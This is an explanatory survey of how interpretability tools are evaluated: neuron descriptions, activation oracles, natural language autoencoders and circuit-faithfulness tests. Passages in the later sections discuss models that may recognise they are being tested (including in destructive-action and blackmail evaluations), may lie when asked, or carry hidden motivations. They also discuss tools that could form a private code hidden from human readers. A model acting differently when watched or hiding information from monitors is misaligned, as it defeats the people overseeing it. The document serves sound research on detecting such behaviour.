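In their experiments, one feature made the model write words related to reputation. The texts that activated it shared no simple property except that such a word might come next, and its input-side description scored only 0.6 on detection. Across features, fuzzing scores and intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated. However, each test used a different description of the feature, so the correlation does not measure how often the same description passes both.

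Two features can also have nearly the same input-side description but different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model answered "green" to a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to texts about green and directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other did not change the answer. The second feature turned out to concern the numerical codes for colours in software. When the model was asked for green's code, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

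Anthropic then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
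| The same, plus words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts that activate it, plus later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when given only the activating texts, which most descriptions rely on. Information about later features helped more, but ten groups are too few for a precise estimate.

Describing a neuron by its output can also make it look simpler. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

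In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used both kinds of description to choose neurons for practical tasks. The neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

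### Goodfire's case for describing neurons

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed hard to describe. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of features scored significantly higher than descriptions of neurons.

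In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread much of this evidence. Cammarata had started the 2023 project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. His preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B count neuron poles, meaning that a neuron's positive and negative activations count separately:

| Result of the audit | Share of neuron poles |
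|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

By comparison, he says about 1.7% of neurons in the 2023 project were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activations for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, also about 1.7%.

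The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things. The 2023 standard requires predictions to capture half of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. Prediction A in the guide-dog example, with a correlation of 0.58, would fail even though it identified the right phrase. A neuron can therefore have one main function and still count as uninterpretable. The models, tools and units counted also differ, so the rise does not show how much more interpretable neurons have become.

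Cammarata explains that the 90% figure depends on two thresholds, one of which is how strong an activation must be to count. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. It counts as responding to one subject if the threshold is high, but may count as responding to several related ones if the threshold is lower. From small samples, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations count.

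The other threshold is what counts as one job. Detecting similar idioms in two languages could count as one job or two. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata considers this one job that has grown, but an evaluator who looked only at the letters would count at least two. Cammarata thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more than the exact percentage.

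The tools can also make a neuron's activations look less related than they are. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat". The tool missed the connection because it used only the preceding text.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on the neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, so this test has the same weakness as the guide dog test.

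Some texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description names something the neuron responds to, but it doesn't rule out other triggers.

Their simulation test is more demanding. They removed a neuron's activations, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair, so the description preserved most of the neuron's effect in those cases. Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have a single dominant role, but that some do have several unrelated ones.

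They argue that the strong activations are the ones that matter. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small networks (experts). Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had independently found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

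inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how far this sparsity extends to other models, using 23 open models and the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has an accurate description, a complete account of one token may thus involve hundreds of thousands of them.

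In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions the choice of neurons. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. Counting that expert raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because each expert received only similar tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this applies to the model Goodfire studied, and plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

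testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used, since descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail in the unusual situations where developers most need them. The post proposes testing them on gibberish, on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safety training. It also proposes comparing each prediction with what someone could work out from the prompt alone, the same baseline that no interpretability tool beat in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments.

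## Scoring free-text readings of activations

A description of a neuron or feature covers one unit across many texts, but auditors often need to know what a model represents at one point in one text. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe this in ordinary sentences, which are easy to read but hard to check.

### How the two tools work

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, records activations from one layer, and writes a question after a row of placeholder tokens. While the oracle processes these tokens, software rescales each recorded activation and adds it to the oracle's own activations at one of the placeholders. The oracle then answers the question in words.

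The oracles in *Activation Oracles* learned from about a million examples for which the researchers already knew the right answer. They answered questions about the instructions a model had received, answered yes/no questions about texts, and predicted the words just before or after the recorded activations.

An NLA can learn without such answers. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both parts on these guesses. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that helped the reconstructor recover the activation.

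### The reconstruction score

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the data are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their mean is (2, 2), and each is at a squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2 from it. If the reconstructor produces (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), each squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the FVE is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A reconstructor that always produced (2, 2), regardless of the readings, would score 0. One that swapped the two activations would have a squared error of 8 on each and score 1 − 8/2 = −3.

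Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically measured an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 0.8 after it. A higher FVE does not always mean more informative readings. Their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than their NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether readings contain information that the activation should hold.

### How false readings can reconstruct well

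A description can be false and still let the reconstructor recover the activation. If a verbaliser always describes exercise blogs as "a book about fitness", the reconstructor can learn that the phrase stands for exercise blogs.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one NLA normally and started another from statements that Claude had made false on purpose. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how accurate the readings' claims about the text were:

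| Starting material | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Accuracy of claims before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, although nearly everything the second one writes is false. This may be partly because even the false statements usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67.

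When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 rounds. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it could not help distinguish them. Training may not remove a false statement that varies with the activation, because such a statement can help distinguish one activation from another.

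*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures usefulness and truth separately. One judge model answers questions using only the reading, another checks the reading's claims against the source text, and a third looks for unclear or contradictory writing. In one example, the source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The reading correctly indicates that the text is about someone's real name, but gives the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

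This combination was typical of the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. From the reading alone, the judge picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates in 97% to 99% of cases, but the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. The second range may overstate the problem, since a reading can be correct about something that is not in the text. For example, when Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit", the word had not yet appeared, so a judge who saw only the preceding text would have found no support for it.

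Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three models. An index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose as FVE rose, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so these correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation. On Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat.

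The score can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. If a reading correctly narrows this to left or right, the reconstructor still has to choose one direction. If it chooses left, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average. Its lowest possible average error without the reading is also 2, so the verbaliser gets no reward for the information.

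Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards readings that help to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "left or right" is now enough to identify the direction. The results after training were:

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the text, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
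|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's readings are about as useful and contain fewer unsupported claims, but those claims are still the majority.

### Which statements deserve trust

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues split readings of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into individual claims and had another model check each one against the text. According to Zhang and Turner, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, a reading of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

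Another check uses the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, the error rose more when they deleted true claims than false ones, and more when they deleted false but related claims than unrelated ones. These averages are noisy, so the test provides little evidence about any single claim.

The researchers also read the last ten tokens of each text separately and found that claims that recurred across these readings were more likely to be true, so they read NLAs for recurring themes. All of this evidence comes from claims about the text, and nobody has shown that the same rules hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

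The verbaliser and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which word choice or order carries information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the readings, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before reconstruction. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising the readings lowered it much more, but summarising also removes content. The results are good evidence against a code based on exact wording, but these tests can't detect a code based on content. For example, if the verbaliser used "a book about fitness" to mean an exercise blog, the French translation could still carry that meaning to the reconstructor.

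Rewarding accuracy directly can make readings vaguer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones while they trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B. False claims became rarer, but mainly because the readings became less specific. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the accuracy reward mentioned only a "likely university setting". When the researchers applied the reward only in a final 50 rounds of training, accuracy improved substantially and vagueness rose only a little.

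Their tests also show why FVE is a poor guide to when training should stop. During the first 100 rounds, readings became better at identifying how Qwen solved a maths problem and when the author of a text had lived. They then became worse at both while reconstruction kept improving.

### Reading the prompt instead of the model

A tool can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. An activation contains a lot of information about the preceding text, so the tool might reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any reader of the prompt could. Researchers call this text inversion.

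In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that a model given only the input text matched or beat activation-reading tools on a common set of tests. They also trained a model to recover the text from an activation, then answered questions from the recovered text. This method matched the activation-reading tool on half of the tasks.

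Text inversion can produce a high FVE too. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of each text, without a reading, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, which is within the range of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finished NLAs. An evaluator who wants to know what a reading adds therefore needs to compare its FVE with the score from a piece of the prompt, as well as with 0.

One remedy is to ask about information that exists only in the model's weights. *Activation Oracles* used models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, researchers trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. Oracles for three open models identified attributes such as the person's favourite food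 about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. NLAs passed a similar test when they helped auditors uncover a motivation that training had hidden in a model.

Bazzani and Mossing instead looked for information that a model uses but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age, native language or historical period, using 32 wordings. It was almost always more accurate when given NLA readings than when given the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a strong auditor might not need the readings. The verbaliser may also have learned to make these inferences itself.

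*Building Better Activation Oracles* introduced AObench in June 2026, a set of 11 tests designed to make text inversion less useful. They include:

| Test | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|
| Same words, different contexts | Give different answers when identical tokens come from different contexts |
| Missing information | Notice that a problem lacks a fact needed to solve it |
| Interrupted reasoning | Predict the answer the model would give if forced to stop |
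| Backtracking | Predict whether the model is about to revise its reasoning |

The original oracle scored 0.244, on a scale where guessing scores 0. Better question-and-answer data, with questions about what the model would write next that were meant to be hard to answer from the text so far, raised this to 0.310. Reading several layers, training on the model's own writing and adding the activations more strongly raised it further to 0.435.

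The scoring method also matters. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, resulting in an AUROC of 0.83. The oracle's score for explaining why a model was about to backtrack rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received the last 50 activations instead of one.

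In a single run, the researchers also trained a model on the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They do not consider this strong evidence, but it agrees with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that neither oracles nor NLAs improved predictions made from the transcript.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) takes a stricter approach by filling in templates for a story and a marketplace scene. The template and the position in the text determine exactly what an activation can contain. Researchers can therefore check whether a claim is true of the activation and not just of the text, which may include details the activation has lost.

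### Confidence and blind spots

Oracles usually give an answer even when the answer is a guess. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether a confidence score could identify the guesses. They used four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, and the AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

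| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes when asked | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Choice among the 20 possible words | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence score an oracle writes is not a reliable guide to its accuracy. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right in only 21.7% of cases, a calibration error of 0.783.

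Giving the oracle the 20 candidates as a contrast class also raised its accuracy, from 22–43% to 53–65%. When it answered in free text, nearly all its wrong answers were words like "secret" or "password", which take probability away from the right word. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates, so checking whether samples agree is more practical. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that accuracy on secret words rose from 46.6% to 94.3% when researchers kept only answers that at least 8 of 10 samples shared, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

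Agreement does not help if the oracle consistently fails to report something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from Qwen3-8B models that each hid a word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen recovered the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words and 35% for oracles trained on models hiding the same word.

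A simple classifier could still identify the word from the oracle's internal activations, and undoing the oracle's training in some middle layers made the word more likely to appear in its answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore a concept that was present throughout its training and did not help it answer the questions. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

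### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Unlike a secret word, Claude's suspicion that it is being tested has no known answer to check readings against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used three manipulations to test whether readings track this suspicion. They took readings at 50 random tokens in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one reading referred to a test. The grading model's labels matched those of two researchers on 97% of 186 examples.

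| Manipulation | Predicted change in awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | Higher on tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% of coding sessions |
| Add or subtract a direction for "being tested" in the activations | Higher when added, lower when subtracted | As predicted on all six tests |
| Rewrite test prompts to look more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, but several differences were within noise |

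Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often free-text readings of Claude's activations indicated that it suspected it was being tested. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The rate was above 5% on ten tests, and on seven of those Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

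The 4% comes from 2 of 50 coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat it as an approximate noise floor. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%, so a test that scores just above 5% is not clearly different from real use.

Adding the direction for "being tested" leaves the prompt unchanged, so a tool that only reconstructed the prompt should not react to it. The NLA did react, which makes text inversion a less likely explanation. However, the researchers derived the direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. The experiment shows that the NLA can detect this concept when someone inserts it, but it doesn't show that Claude suspects a test on its own.

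The results also do not show that the percentages are calibrated. A rate of 20% does not mean that Claude believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and the rate depends on how many tokens the researchers read. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 10 readings would wrongly flag about 10% of transcripts and 50 readings about 39%. The method can also miss suspicion. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, Claude's written output mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the readings did. Even readings of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

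Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the readings to asking the model whether the conversation was a test, because the question may prompt the model to draw a conclusion it had not reached before, and because the model might lie. They suggest that a verbaliser is less able to draw new conclusions, since it receives only one activation. But the verbaliser is still a language model, and it could wrongly infer from traces of a test-like prompt that the model was suspicious.

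## Testing a proposed circuit by intervening on the network

A free-text reading describes what an activation represents, but not which components produced it or use it. A proposed circuit is a claim about those components, so researchers can test it by removing or altering them and measuring how the output changes. The most studied case is the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed to explain how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

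On their account, GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, rules out any name that occurs twice and writes the one that is left. The 26 attention heads divide the work as follows:

| Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token, previous token and induction heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and record where |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence, so that later heads pay less attention to "John" |
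| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output along one route through the network with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference fell. This identified the heads that affect the output directly. They then used the same method to find the heads those depend on.

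### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues apply mean ablation to every attention head outside it. They leave the feed-forward networks running, although the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer. The circuit therefore describes only the attention heads' part of the computation.

Let *F* be the average logit difference between the correct name and the other name. *M* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and *C* \ *K* is the circuit after removing a set of parts *K*. The three criteria are:

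- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
- Completeness: |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| should be small for every set *K* of the circuit's parts.
- Minimality: for each part *v*, there should be some set *K* of other parts for which |*F*(*C* \ (*K* and *v*)) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large.

Suppose a main head adds 3 to the logit difference and the other heads add 0.5. A backup head normally adds nothing, but adds 2.5 if the main head is missing. A researcher who has not noticed the backup head proposes a circuit without it:

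| Heads removed | Full model | Circuit without the backup head | Circuit with the backup head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Main head | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Main head and backup head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first circuit is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing the main head leaves it 2.5 below the full model. The table also shows why minimality needs the set *K*. Removing the backup head from an intact circuit changes nothing, so the head looks superfluous, but removing it after the main head lowers the logit difference by 2.5.

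When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added the eight most influential of these other heads to the circuit.

The finished circuit has a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovers 87% of it. Its 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, too many to test completeness on all of them. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads affected the circuit and the model similarly. But a search that picked heads one at a time to maximize the mismatch between the two found sets that produced a mismatch of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Parts of the model outside the circuit evidently still do the task when those heads are removed.

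Every head passed the minimality test, although some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A smaller circuit, without the negative and backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, but it was much easier to prove that it was incomplete. Choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the circuit that leaves out more of the mechanism.

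Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model rules out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model preferred "John" in 23% of these passages, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

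### How the score depends on the test

The 87% figure comes from one way of running the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices an experimenter has to make, including which values to substitute and whether to remove whole heads or single connections between them. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

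They then varied the test for the Mary and John circuit:

| Change to the test | Share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Cut connections outside the circuit instead of removing whole heads | Rises |
| Substitute the output from another sentence instead of an average | Falls |
| Ignore the positions in the sentence at which each head is supposed to work | Falls |
| Average over more sentences | Rises |
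| Use only sentences that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went") | Rises |

Wang and colleagues described specific connections at specific positions, so the test that best matches their claim is the one that takes positions into account when cutting connections. Its median was well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the results before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average. But it recovers 75% on the first sentence and 200% on the second, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

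The example also shows that a good average can hide poor agreement on individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero for those sentences. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

Using a network whose circuit is known may not settle which test is right. The tool Tracr compiles hand-written programs into the weights of small transformers. One such program computes the share of characters so far that are the letter "x". In the compiled network, one connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input (resampling) therefore does no damage, but replacing it with zero (zero ablation) destroys the position information. The connection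 therefore counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

This difference had distorted an earlier comparison of three programs that search for circuits automatically. The programs used resampling or an approximation to it, but they were scored against a list of the connections needed under zero ablation, so all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues changed the list to match the programs' ablation, adapted two of the programs to score connections instead of whole heads, and found that all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The correct circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts, because both help define the task.

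### Significance tests for circuits

A recovery of 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing what score would count as good. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the three criteria into statistical tests.

The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each input. If the two are interchangeable, each should score higher about half the time, and the test allows anything from 40% to 60%. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still statistically related to the full model's. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the two sets of scores should be unrelated.

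The minimality test needs a baseline for how much removing an unnecessary connection changes the score. To get one, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and record the change in score, repeating this thousands of times. Removing any of the circuit's original connections should change the score more than most of these removals do.

They tested two compiled Tracr programs and four circuits that researchers had found in trained networks:

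| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence ("Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs…") | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in a program's documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year ("from the year 1973 to the year 19…") | fail | fail | fail |

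These tests are strict. The equivalence test would fail even a circuit that scored only 1% below the model on every input, because the circuit would never outscore the model. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it looks, since it means only that the test found no significant discrepancy. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss a real discrepancy.

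Removing about 20% of the connections in the Mary and John circuit, or about 50% of those in the circuit for years, has little effect on the circuit's faithfulness. This can be reconciled with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head matters, because they tested heads rather than connections and could first remove other heads to make a backup's contribution visible. Shi and colleagues remove connections from an otherwise intact circuit, so some of the connections they call unnecessary may serve as backups.

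The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. The Mary and John circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing it also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. But when the researchers substituted values from altered prompts, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

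### Copying a value from one run into another

Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it represents. An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim by giving a component the value it would have had on another input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, illustrate it with the hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the 1:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small program with a variable for the carry, and choose the part of the network's activations that supposedly represents it.
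2. Take two sums, such as 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and 30 + 47, where it is 0.
3. Run the program on 17 + 25, but set the carry to 0, its value in the second sum. The program now answers 32 instead of 42.
4. Run the network on 30 + 47 and record the chosen activations.
5. Run the network on 17 + 25 with those activations copied in, and check whether it also answers 32.

Repeating this for many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

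accuracy = pairs on which the network and the program give the same output after the swap / all pairs

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses this percentage to measure partial success, because a network rarely matches a program in every case.

The choice of pairs affects the score. If neither sum has a carry, the program predicts that the swap will change nothing, so even copying activations unrelated to carrying will usually produce the predicted answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore concentrates on pairs for which the swap should change the output. Pairs for which the swap should change nothing are still useful, because they can show that the copied activations contain more than the carry.

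### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

The theory behind these swaps, causal abstraction, sets a stricter standard. A program is an abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating its state into the program's variables always gives the same result as making the corresponding intervention in the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

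τ(Run(*L* after intervention *i*)) = Run(*H* after intervention ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the program, τ translates states, and ω translates interventions.

One of their examples is a task with four inputs. The answer is "yes" if the first two inputs are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. The program computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. In a small hand-built network, two hidden units handle the first pair. One computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the other *x*₂ − *x*₁, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. If the inputs are equal, both units output zero. Otherwise, exactly one output is positive. The program's variable "the first pair is equal" therefore corresponds to the two units having the same value.

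This is a constructive abstraction, because each variable has its own separate group of units. The separation matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory also does not specify which interventions to test. A reported accuracy of 95% therefore measures agreement on the sample of swaps the experimenter chose.

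Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the equality task in which a search for such groups failed, but rotating the space of activations revealed the variables. A variable can be a direction in this space that combines the activations of many units. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines an experiment to test for such variables, in which researchers apply a reversible transformation, such as a rotation, to the activations, swap part of the result and then undo the transformation. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation by adjusting it until the swaps have the predicted effects.

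Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain differences between inputs do not matter to certain components. Researchers therefore replace each component's value with its value on another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, this resampling should preserve the model's behaviour (Asiaee, 2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*).

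Wang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind. They believed that the duplicate token and induction heads' outputs encode where the repeated name first occurred, not which name it is. Replacing these outputs with the same heads' outputs on sentences that had different names in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of altering the S-inhibition heads. Replacing them with outputs that indicated a different position had at least 88% of that effect. A simple ablation would have shown that the heads matter, but not which of the two kinds of information they pass on.

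Full causal scrubbing is more demanding because it treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues think the method is often impractical.

### A benchmark for methods

Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods under fixed conditions. One part scores methods that find circuits, and the other scores methods that find variables such as the carry in addition. The main tasks are the Mary and John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The benchmark fixes the altered prompt for each input, which removes one of the choices that Miller and colleagues found influential. It also keeps a private test set.

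The circuit score starts from

*f* = [logit difference of the circuit − logit difference with everything ablated] / [logit difference of the full model − logit difference with everything ablated]

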